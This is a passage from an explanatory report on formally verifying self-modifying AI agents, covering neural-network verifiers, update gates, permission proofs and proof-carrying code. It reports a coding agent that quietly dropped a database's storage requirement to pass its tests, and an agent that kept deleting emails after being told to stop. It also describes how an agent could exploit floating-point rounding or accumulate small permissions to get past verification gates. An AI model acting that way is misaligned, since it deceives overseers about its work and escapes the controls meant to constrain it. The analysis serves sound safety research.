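- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is active and y = x, which is at most 1.
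- If x is below 0, neither is active and y = 0.

In the only other combination, the second unit is active and the first is inactive. The solver discards this case because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. No case breaks the specification, so it holds for every x in the range.

A quicker method, bound propagation, computes the range of each unit's output in turn, without splitting. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification. Modern verifiers use such bounds to settle as many units as they can and split only on the rest.

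Reluplex also puts off splitting. It starts from trial values that break some of the units' rules, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, it could often settle the rest from the bounds. Its worst case is still very slow. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

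### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four.

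One check exposed a fault. If a network has just advised a weak left turn and the vertical separation is large, it should either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". The solver found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

A different property failed on 35 networks, but the fault was in the specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the developers later judged the result acceptable. An automatic approval check that enforced the specification would have rejected all 35 networks.

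All these proofs are about the advice the network gives. They do not establish whether aircraft that follow the advice will stay apart, because that depends on how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Eleven took part in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

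Checks on the ACAS Xu networks once took from seconds to days, and now have a limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The networks in the competition vary greatly in size:

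| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What a tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | A range of similar sentences gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right throughout a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to an image don't alter its label |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The same |
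| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to about 150,000 | The same, for changes to one pixel or to all of them |

Proofs about the largest networks cover the narrowest properties. A tool may prove that a network's label for one photograph of a dog stays the same if every pixel changes slightly, but this is very far from proving that the network recognises dogs. Making such proofs possible also tends to reduce accuracy. One image classifier, trained to make proofs easier, labelled 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0 per cent against small changes.

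The competition's transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The sentence classifier is closer to an agent's work, since one version screens medical questions put to a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies those numbers. The proof covers only the small network. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves verifying a complete large language model.

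Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample. The winner did so once, and the worst performer did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false "proved" can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. They eventually want each tool to produce a proof that can be checked separately. A regulator should probably want the same, because it could then trust a small checker instead of a large and fast-changing verifier.

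### Reusing a proof after an update

Suppose retraining changes one weight in the small network above, so that its output becomes

y′ = max(0, x) − 0.9 × max(0, x − 1)

At x = 2 the output is now 1.1, which violates the specification. The old proof did not reveal this, because it applied only to the old weights.

Incremental verification reduces the work needed for a new proof. The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the case splits that worked for the old network, provided that the new one has the same architecture. In the example, the same three cases apply and only the algebra needs redoing. When x is at least 1, y′ = 0.9 + 0.1x, which is at most 1.1. The verifier still checks every case with the new weights, so unhelpful old splits waste time but can't produce a false proof. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers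 the reverse situation, where the network stays the same and the question changes. That would help if a regulator added a requirement for a system already in use.

Differential verification bounds the difference between the outputs of two versions of a network. Verifying each version separately can give a loose bound on that difference. Simple bounds put y between −1 and 2 and y′ between −0.9 and 2, which shows only that the two differ by at most 3. *ReluDiff* (2020) tracks the difference itself through the network. The first unit is identical in both versions, and the second contributes a difference of 0.1 × max(0, x − 1), so y′ exceeds y by at most 0.1.

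*NeuroDiff* (2020) refines this approach. The user supplies two networks, a range of inputs and a tolerance ε, and the tool tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than ε. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) also covers the looser requirement that both networks rank the same answer first. This is often enough for a classifier, because its scores are used only to choose a label.

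A differential bound directly limits how much a network's behaviour can change, so the developer can reuse the old proof for the updated network. If the old output y never exceeds 1 and the new output y′ is within 0.1 of y, then y′ never exceeds 1.1. If the approved limit were 1.2, the update could go ahead without a new proof. But three such updates could raise the output to 1.3 unless the developer compares each one with the approved version.

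A developer can also verify a range of weights before any update exists. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) includes a method that replaces each weight with an interval. Suppose the second unit's weight in the example can be anything from 0.8 to 1. The highest possible output is then 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so every network in the range meets a limit of 1.2, and the weight can change within its interval without another proof. Wider intervals leave more room for learning, but they loosen the bounds, eventually too much to prove anything useful.

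Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest region of weights they can certify as safe. If training produces weights outside the region, their method moves the weights back to a point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so it suits an agent that chooses its own training data. They tested the method on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adapting a model to several languages. In these experiments, though, "safe" meant keeping enough accuracy on an earlier task. They had to estimate that accuracy from a sample, so the guarantee has some probability of being wrong.

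Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method avoids re-evaluating the whole model for regulators or auditors after each update. A certified region would suit an FDA change plan, since the maker could describe the region in advance and the check on each update is mechanical. The FDA would still have to agree that accuracy on old data is the right thing to protect.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

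Most of these proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. In standard double precision, a computer that works from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it did the subtraction first, it would get 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from identical weights.

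Reluplex had this weakness too. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

Rounding errors are usually tiny and may be unlikely to make a verifier fail by accident, but a deliberate failure is easier to arrange. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that someone who can choose a network's inputs or weights can exploit rounding to make a verifier give the wrong result. A self-modifying agent chooses its own weights. If its training rewards it for getting updates accepted, it might find weights that exploit rounding in this way, even if nobody intended it to.

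One remedy is to widen the verifier's bounds enough to cover every possible rounding error. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another remedy is to build the network from whole numbers, which don't need this kind of rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding errors for certificates based on Lipschitz constants, which the next proposal also uses.

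### The case against classifying changes

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) argues that gates for self-improving AI should prove changes safe instead of classifying them as safe or unsafe. Scrivens starts from the fact that safe and unsafe changes can look alike.

Suppose a gate scores every proposed change and accepts any that score above a threshold. Unsafe changes score 0 on average and safe ones score 1, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The separation between the curves, written Δ, is then 1, and they overlap heavily. Raising the threshold lets fewer unsafe changes through but also blocks more safe ones.

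If δ is the chance of accepting an unsafe change, the best possible gate accepts a safe one with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Now suppose that the agent will propose a million changes and that the risk budget, the sum of δ over all of them, is 1. The best use of the budget is to spread it evenly, so δ is one in a million at each step. Only one unsafe change in a million scores above 4.75, so that becomes the threshold. A safe change has to score 3.75 standard deviations above its own average to pass, which happens about 87 times in a million. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept only about 87 of them.

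Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies changes. That figure depends on the verifier accepting half of all proposals, a rate the theory doesn't imply. A verifier that could prove only one safe change in 10,000 would accept 100, hardly more than the classifier.

A budget of 1 is also lenient. If all the proposals were unsafe, the gate would have a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one. With a budget of 0.05, which several of the statistical gates use, the ceiling falls from 87 safe changes to about 8.

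Scrivens also proves that if an agent keeps changing forever and δ shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ for any p > 1, the expected number of safe changes accepted stays finite. With a separation of 1 and the inverse-square schedule for a budget of 0.05, that number is less than one. The result need not hold for slower schedules such as 1/(n ln² n), as Scrivens acknowledges, and the JPMorgan design uses a schedule of almost exactly that form. The ceiling for a fixed number of steps still applies to every schedule.

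### How much the separation matters

The whole calculation takes the separation as given, and the ceiling is very sensitive to it. For a million safe proposals and a budget of 1, the formula gives:

| Separation | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | Fewer than 2 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | About 2,900 |
| 4 | About 226,000 |

A developer can increase the separation by gathering more evidence. If one test gives a separation of 1, the average of 16 independent tests gives a separation of 4, because averaging cuts the random variation to a quarter. The statistical gates also gather more evidence when they run more tasks to reach a higher threshold. The theorem therefore limits what a gate can do with a fixed amount of evidence about each change. The limit Wu and colleagues proved for their own gate also assumes a fixed amount of evidence.

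The experiments in Scrivens (2026), *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, support the same conclusion. Scrivens used eighteen classifiers to distinguish safe controllers for a simulated robot from unsafe ones, mostly based on the weights or features calculated from them. All eighteen failed Scrivens's test, including two that had labelled every training example correctly. In three other simulated systems, the measured separation was only 0.06 to 0.09. Scrivens also gave three other gates full use of the simulator. Two of them accepted no unsafe changes and still accepted some safe ones, but they needed far more computation.

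This is a strong argument against judging updates with a low-compute classifier that inspects the weights, but a much weaker one against judging them by running the updated agent on many tasks. It also has a different basis from the theorem that no automatic gate can judge every rewrite correctly, which holds however much information the gate has about the program.

### Accepting any weights inside a ball

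Scrivens's alternative starts from one set of weights, θ₀, that somebody has already shown to be safe. Let m be the safety margin, meaning how far the behaviour at θ₀ is from becoming unsafe. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast behaviour can change as the weights move. The gate accepts new weights θ if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < r, where r = m/L

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, found by squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If that distance is less than r, the behaviour changes by less than L × r, which equals the margin m. The acceptable weights therefore form a ball of radius r around θ₀.

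In one of Scrivens's experiments, a simulated robot has to cross a square without touching three round obstacles. Its controller has 240 weights. The best controller found kept the robot at least 0.326 units from every obstacle, and Scrivens estimated L at 44.57, so the ball's radius is 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073. All 200 random controllers drawn from inside the ball were safe. Checking whether a controller is inside the ball takes about a hundredth of a millisecond, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

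The gate measures every version from the same centre, so small updates can't add up to an escape.

However, the ball is very small. The random changes that Scrivens used to test the classifiers moved each of the 240 weights by about 0.01, which is a distance of about 0.155, or 21 times the ball's radius. The ball gate would reject essentially all of these changes, although about 19 per cent of them were safe. When Scrivens made the changes about 30 times smaller, the gate accepted all 500. It is hardly fair to compare that result with the classifiers', since every change inside the ball is safe and a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well on these smaller changes.

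The ball gate is arguably a classifier too, with distance from θ₀ as its only feature. The theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe weights lie within distance r, so the two kinds of change don't fully overlap on this feature. The gate's advantage comes entirely from the known values of m and L.

Scrivens found the value of 44.57 by sampling, then multiplying the steepest observed change by 2.5 as a precaution, but a value found this way could still be too low. For simulated controllers with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens also calculated values of L that are mathematically certain, and calls the resulting guarantee unconditional. These values make the ball much smaller. At 17,408 weights, the certain value was 6,533, compared with a sampled value of 8.5, and the radius was about 0.00003. A change spread evenly over the weights could then move each one by only about 0.0000002. Even this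 guarantee applies only to the start and target positions on a fixed list, with the obstacles where the simulator puts them.

### The GPT-2 test

Scrivens then tried the ball gate on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The test used a common technique called LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added weights, in this case 147,456.

The model counted as "safe" if its perplexity on held-out text stayed below twice its value after training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The trained model scored 16.3, so the limit was 32.6 and the margin was about 16.3. Scrivens estimated L from random changes to the weights and got 0.168, including a safety factor of five.

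These numbers would give a radius of 16.3/0.168, or about 97. Scrivens instead capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the weight vector, to keep the demonstration meaningful. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it. The gate therefore accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes, or 35.2 per cent.

That percentage depends on how many changes Scrivens drew from each side. With 100 from inside and 100 from outside, the same gate would have scored about 52 per cent. Neither figure predicts how many of a real agent's updates would pass.

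The claim that the gate accepts no unsafe changes depends on the estimate of L, and random sampling is a poor way to find the steepest direction among 147,456 weights. If perplexity changes roughly in a straight line over short distances, the steepest direction is typically about 384 times (the square root of 147,456) as steep as a random one. Even the best of 100 random directions would usually be less than a hundredth as steep as the true maximum, so a safety factor of five is far too small. Training makes the gap more worrying because it is designed to find directions that change the model's behaviour quickly. The 50 clean trials also used random directions, and by the rule of three they would only put the failure rate for random changes below about 6 per cent.

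Scrivens also derived a formula for L in transformers. For a model of GPT-2's size, it gave a radius of 0.00018, enough for about 3.5 training steps, and for a model with 7 billion parameters, it allowed 2.3 steps. Scrivens's derivation includes the amount by which later layers can amplify a change, but these radii appear to leave it out, so the provable radii may be even smaller.

### Whether a language model has a safety margin

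For the robot, m is a distance that a simulator can measure, and a robot that stays clear of the obstacles is safe in the relevant sense. Perplexity isn't connected to harm in this way. A model could learn to put a security flaw into the code it writes, or to reveal a customer's records when it sees a certain phrase, while predicting ordinary text as well as before, so its perplexity would still be near the centre of the safe range.

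A developer could choose a better measure by defining m as the smallest gap, across a list of dangerous requests, between the probability that the model refuses and the probability that it complies. With a bound on L, the developer could then calculate how far the weights could move before any of those refusals was at risk. But the result would cover only the listed requests, and a user can word a request in countless other ways. The ACAS Xu proofs avoid this problem because five numbers describe every encounter and a solver can cover a continuous range of them, whereas no comparable description exists for everything a person might type.

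An agent's actions are sometimes easier to specify than its words. If the agent can only choose among five kinds of payment, for instance, a developer could define m as the gap between the scores of the permitted and forbidden options. The proof would still have to hold for every document and message the agent might read before choosing. A simple limit, such as a maximum payment, is much easier to enforce with a fixed rule outside the model.

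### Moving beyond the first ball

An agent confined to one ball soon reaches its edge. The robot's controller used 95 per cent of its radius to improve its score by about 3 per cent. Scrivens proposes "ball chaining" to let the agent go further. The agent moves to the best weights it has found inside the current ball. The developer then measures the margin again there, estimates a new L, confirms that the weights are safe and draws a new ball around them.

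Without a new measurement, the next ball would be tiny, because an agent that has moved 95 per cent of the way to the edge has a guaranteed margin of only 5 per cent of the original. On a simulated robot arm, moving through ten balls in a row improved the average reward by 4.31 points without an unsafe step. The developer can repeat the check exactly in this setting because the simulator always gives the same result for the same scenarios.

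Scrivens also tried chaining on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Over 200 training steps, the gate accepted 79 per cent of updates and moved to a new ball 42 times, travelling a distance of 234 times the radius of a single ball. The safety checks detected no violations. Scrivens describes this as a test of the mechanism, not of whether the safety check was adequate. The values of L were again estimates.

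In a second version of the experiment, Scrivens replaced the original check with a stricter one that used 50 prompts covering five types of attack. The gate accepted a similar share of updates, but the stricter check caught 20 violations that the simpler one would have missed. A chain that relied on the simpler check could have drawn its next ball around weights that were already unsafe, and the distance test would then have accepted everything nearby.

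For a language model, the decision to start a new ball therefore depends on a test that sorts weights into safe and unsafe, and Scrivens's theorem is a reason not to rely on such a test. The ball lets the developer run this test less often, but the developer still needs either an error budget for the checks, as with the statistical gates, or a way to prove that each new centre is safe.

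## Proofs about an agent's permissions and code

A developer who can't prove much about a language model can still prove things about the software around it, such as that it carries out only permitted actions, whatever the model proposes. Retraining the model or rewriting its prompts doesn't affect such a proof, but new permissions or new control code can invalidate it. Tools can now check changes to permissions and control code before they take effect, and language models have made the proofs much easier to write. Somebody still has to specify everything that matters, and an agent can still do serious harm through actions that its permissions allow.

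### Assuming the model might do anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the AI as an unconstrained source of actions. A payments agent, for example, might request a transfer of any amount to any account. The developer has to prove that the containment layer, the code between the model and the outside world, enforces the policy for every request the model could make. The braking proof for run-time assurance likewise allows for the worst command the controller could give.

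This works only for limits that the layer can enforce using the requested action and the state it tracks. The payments agent's daily limit qualifies, but a ban on paying fraudsters doesn't, unless the layer has a reliable list of them.

An instruction in a prompt does not guarantee that an agent will obey it. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, points out that a model weighs the instruction against everything else it has learned, and that the instruction may be lost over a long conversation. One of Lambert's examples is Summer Yue, an AI worker at Meta, whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk and continued after she told it to stop.

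### How OpenShell compares two sets of permissions

NVIDIA's OpenShell software runs agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests against a policy, which can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. An agent that reaches a limit can propose a change to the policy, but a person has final approval.

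Long-running agents may make many such proposals. Watson (September 2026) argued in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* that human review of permissions breaks down at that scale, and described a prover that could help. The prover turns policies into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. If Z3 finds such values, it returns them as an example. Otherwise, it usually proves that none exist.

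The first version, which the OpenShell contributor zredlined (2026) submitted in April, looked for ways data could leave the sandbox and ways an agent could get around a ban on writing. *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a June draft in the project's code repository, adds a direct comparison between a proposed policy and a maximum policy that a security team has approved. The proposed policy passes only if it allows nothing outside the maximum.

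Suppose the approved policy lets one program, gh, read the issues (bug reports and requests) of one software project on GitHub. Each action x has a program, a host, a port, a method and a path, and the policy becomes this formula:

```
old(x) = program is gh
         AND host is api.github.com
         AND port is 443
         AND method is GET
         AND path matches /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues/*
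```

GET is the method for reading, and the asterisk stands for any single name. The agent now proposes a rule, new(x), with the same first four conditions but a different path:

```
path is /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/issues/123
```

The solver looks for an action that the new rule allows and the old one forbids:

```
new(x) AND NOT old(x)
```

For old(x) to be false, one of its five conditions has to fail. Any action that satisfies new(x) meets the first four, and its path has to be that of issue 123, which matches the old pattern and so meets the fifth. No action can therefore satisfy new(x) but not old(x), and the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the formula. This proves that the new rule allows nothing the old one did not.

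Now suppose the agent asks for every path under `/repos/NVIDIA/`. The formula is satisfiable this time, and the solver returns a counterexample:

```
program: gh
host:    api.github.com
port:    443
method:  GET
path:    /repos/NVIDIA/
```

The new rule allows this request and the old one forbids it, so the check rejects the proposal. Judging this counterexample is easier for a reviewer than comparing two long policy files. The proof of containment covers every possible path, whereas a test could try only some.

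Google has released a similar tool for rules written in its policy language, CEL. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. An agent might shorten it to "in production and port 80, or port 443". Without brackets, the shorter version allows port 443 everywhere. The tool catches the mistake when asked whether the two rules are equivalent.

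### Small requests that add up

Because the approved maximum is fixed, no series of accepted proposals can take the agent beyond it. The agent's permissions can still grow a lot if that maximum is broad, so the OpenShell draft also scores how far each proposal extends the current policy. Its most cautious budget allows one new grant with a score of 1.

| Proposed change | Score | Within the budget? |
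|---|---|---|
| Read one more named issue | 1 | Yes |
| Connect to one new host | 1 | Yes |
| Read every path under `/repos/NVIDIA/` | 7 | No |
| Replace inspected access to a host with a raw connection | 9 | No |

A raw connection scores highest because the supervisor can detect which program is connecting to which host, but not whether a request reads or deletes a file. The draft has a separate check for raw connections to services where the agent has credentials.

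The scores measure how broad a permission is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A new host scores 1 whether it belongs to a well-known software library or to an attacker. The budget also compares each proposal only with the current policy, so one-point requests can add up. Only the maximum limits the total, so a security team has to set the maximum as though the agent will eventually use all of it.

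### Policies the solver can't compare

The draft doesn't yet handle every kind of rule. Suppose the maximum policy allows full access to a service except for writing to its administration pages. If the check ignored the exception, it would wrongly approve an agent's request to write to those pages. The draft therefore rejects any proposal when either policy contains such exceptions. It does the same for several other features, including limits on tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also rejects the proposal if Z3 can't reach an answer. These rejections keep the gate sound for the actions it models, but they will block some harmless changes.

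OpenShell is moving to Cedar, a policy language developed by Amazon that makes policies easier to compare. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) explained in November that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches the right answer. This is consistent with the theorem that no automatic gate can judge every rewrite correctly, because the theorem concerns programs in general and Cedar policies are much simpler.

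Raman also expects Cedar to lead to temporal policies, in which a permission can depend on what happened earlier. These would help with harmful combinations of permitted actions, which the containment query misses because it considers one action at a time. For example, a temporal policy could forbid an agent from emailing outsiders once it has opened a customer file.

Even a complete comparison proves something only about the policy as written. A bug in the supervisor could let forbidden requests through. If a badly designed service deletes a record in response to a GET request, a policy that looks read-only will allow the deletion.

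### Amazon's checkers and current products

The method is much older than agents. Watson traces it to proofs about the access policies that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to control who can reach their servers and stored files. Amazon's tool Zelkova, which John Backes and colleagues described in 2018, translates these policies into formulas and can prove, for instance, that no outsider can read a given store of files. In 2022 Neha Rungta of Amazon reported that the company was running a billion solver queries a day. Companies can therefore compare permissions by proof quickly and routinely, but nobody can yet do this for the behaviour of a large language model.

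AWS now advises customers who use agents to produce weekly reports from its Access Analyzer, which is built on this technology, and to set up immediate alerts for changes to an agent's permissions. A weekly report can reveal an excessive permission only after the agent has had time to use it, whereas OpenShell's comparison is meant to run before a change takes effect.

*Policy Prover*, one of the tools independent developers have built around OpenShell, checks a sandbox's active policy for rules that interact badly. For example, a read-only folder can become writable because another rule attaches a writable folder inside it. People easily miss such interactions when they read the rules one at a time.

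In most companies, the security team decides what an agent may access and can adopt a check like this without asking a regulator. A proof of containment directly addresses the team's concern. It would help a hospital's medical staff less, because they also need to know whether the agent's permitted actions are good.

### Proof-carrying code

An agent that rewrites its own tools needs another kind of check, because code is much harder to analyse than a list of permissions. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University worked on a version of this problem in the 1990s. They wanted an operating system to run small programs from strangers inside its kernel, the central part, where a faulty program can crash the whole machine. Their solution, proof-carrying code, leaves most of the work to whoever supplies the program:

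1. The receiver publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The receiver works out from the program itself exactly what statement needs proving.
4. A small checker verifies that the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the receiver runs the program.

Suppose the program examines network packets, and the policy forbids it to read beyond the end of a packet. A packet has n bytes, numbered from 0. If the program contains the instruction "if n > 20, read byte 20", the producer has to prove that

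for every n, if n > 20, then 20 < n

which is obvious. Now suppose the producer removes the length test to make the program faster. The statement becomes "for every n, 20 < n". This is false for a packet of 10 bytes, so no valid proof exists and the receiver will reject the program.

The receiver doesn't need to trust the producer, know how it found the proof or inspect the program by hand. A proof about some other program won't work, because the receiver derives the statement to be proved from the program it is about to run. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking each step is simple. In Necula and Lee's 1996 experiments with packet filters, checking took one to three milliseconds. The filters then ran without safety checks and were faster than filters made safe by the other methods tested.

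Using a proof checker suits language models, which can produce a convincing argument with a mistake in it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. *Proofs, Not Prayers* calls the use of such checks to confine AI "scalable formal oversight".

### An agent that edits its own tools

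Proof-carrying code could be used to decide which edits an agent may make to its own harness. Suppose the payments agent that may send £50,000 a day without a signature can rewrite the tool that enforces this limit. To save time, it changes the tool to handle requests in parallel.

The agent has already sent £45,000 when two requests for £4,000 each arrive together. The tool reads the day's total for each request, calculates that the payment would bring it to £49,000, and approves both, so the agent has now sent £53,000. Tests that submit one request at a time would never reveal the fault. A proof has to cover every order in which the steps can happen, so the agent can't produce a valid one until it makes one request wait for the other.

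Programmers call this a race condition, and race conditions occur in real agent software. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude apply formal verification tools to the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. A few prompts produced 16 proposed changes to fix bugs and race conditions. Finding bugs this way doesn't prove that the rest of the kit is correct.

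The lean-zip project comes closer to a working gate. It is a data compression program written in Lean, which can run programs as well as check proofs. The specification is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x

AI agents repeatedly changed lean-zip to make it faster, and the project accepted a change only if the proof still worked. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust, a language known for speed. Other programs were faster than both, and lean-zip used more memory.

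But a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this equation and run extremely fast. Only a separate measurement of file size would show that it had stopped compressing anything.

As with the statistical gates, a self-modifying agent must not be able to edit the specification, the checker or the program that installs new versions. The method also works only for code. An agent can't attach a proof to a new prompt, because nobody can state precisely what the prompt will make the model do. The limits that the containment layer enforces hold without such a proof, because the layer's own proof covers any request the agent might make.

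### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, the obvious objection to these proofs was how much work they took. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, published a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) states that such work used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

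The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test calls the library at a particular entry point. Claude turned the tests into specifications and then proved that the code meets them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could never show this, because there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that size.

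Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, a compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or some 33 per instruction. No person could read all this, but nobody has to if they trust the proof checker, a program called Rocq.

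Many of the proofs failed at first because the software was faulty. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The failed proofs are some of the best evidence for the method, since OSS-Fuzz had already tested the libraries.

Calling the 123 libraries "secure" overstates the guarantee. The proofs would still hold for a library that never crashed but always returned the wrong answer. They don't cover an application that calls a library in a way the fuzz tests never did. They also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few phones or servers use, and running in a simplified model of Linux. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but they don't cover the different compiled code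 that runs on an ordinary laptop.

Some other parts of the project went further. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, another compression program, conforms to the published standard for its format. This proof covers correct results, which are harder to specify than the absence of crashes.

### Whether cost is still the main barrier

The traditional example of how much work a proof can take is seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of source code. Nanjing University's *Recent Research Progress* (2026) reports that verifying it took more than 11 person-years. This is not directly comparable with the work on the 123 libraries, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash.

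Google DeepMind's work on the Signal messaging protocol is a better comparison. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that Signal's reference software has several important security properties, including forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a user's keys. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, and the proofs apply to the unmodified code of a program already in wide use. In pure mathematics, Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely by itself, wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

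For conventional software with a clear specification, writing the proof is probably no longer the main obstacle, and the specification has become a larger share of the work. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, which people have to trust or check themselves. That is only 1 line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is more than twice the length of seL4's source code. A mistake in those lines could make the proofs meaningless without the checker detecting it.

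Chaudhuri and colleagues used a human-guided agent to write the specifications and separate agents to find the proofs. Lean accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. This approach is very close to proof-carrying code. A regulator could adopt the same division of work, with the developer's agents producing the proof and the regulator spending its time on the specification.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how to prove a property and now ask which properties they can prove. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but is little reassured to hear that a system has been verified, because verified systems can still have bugs.

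The 123 libraries avoided much of this problem because their fuzz tests already existed and almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. No similar collection of tests exists for what a bank's agent should never do to a customer. The resources required also remain a barrier to proofs about network weights. An agent that revises its code every night would need each proof by morning, which is easier for a small tool than for a large program.

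### The database that stopped storing data

Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data. The new version passed its tests but was useless as a database.

A proof might not have caught this either. Suppose the specification required only that reading an entry always return the last value written to it. A program that kept everything in temporary memory would satisfy that while the computer stayed on, and would be much faster because writing to a disk is slow, but the first power cut would erase everything. To rule this out, the specification must also require that a value survive a restart once the database has confirmed the write. The proof then needs a model of how a power cut affects the computer and the disk, and the model has to be right about when data are actually on the disk.

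A developer specifying a database might not write down that it must keep users' data, perhaps because this seems obvious. Human programmers usually respect such unstated requirements because they know what the product is for. An agent optimising for speed has a reason to find and drop them, since doing so often saves time. Each round of optimisation therefore tests the specification for omissions as well as testing the code.

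Databases are well understood, and their designers have had decades to learn what to specify. An approver could reuse such a specification for many products. Writing a specification is harder when the harm happens in the physical world, because the specification must also describe people and their surroundings.

### Harm within the permissions

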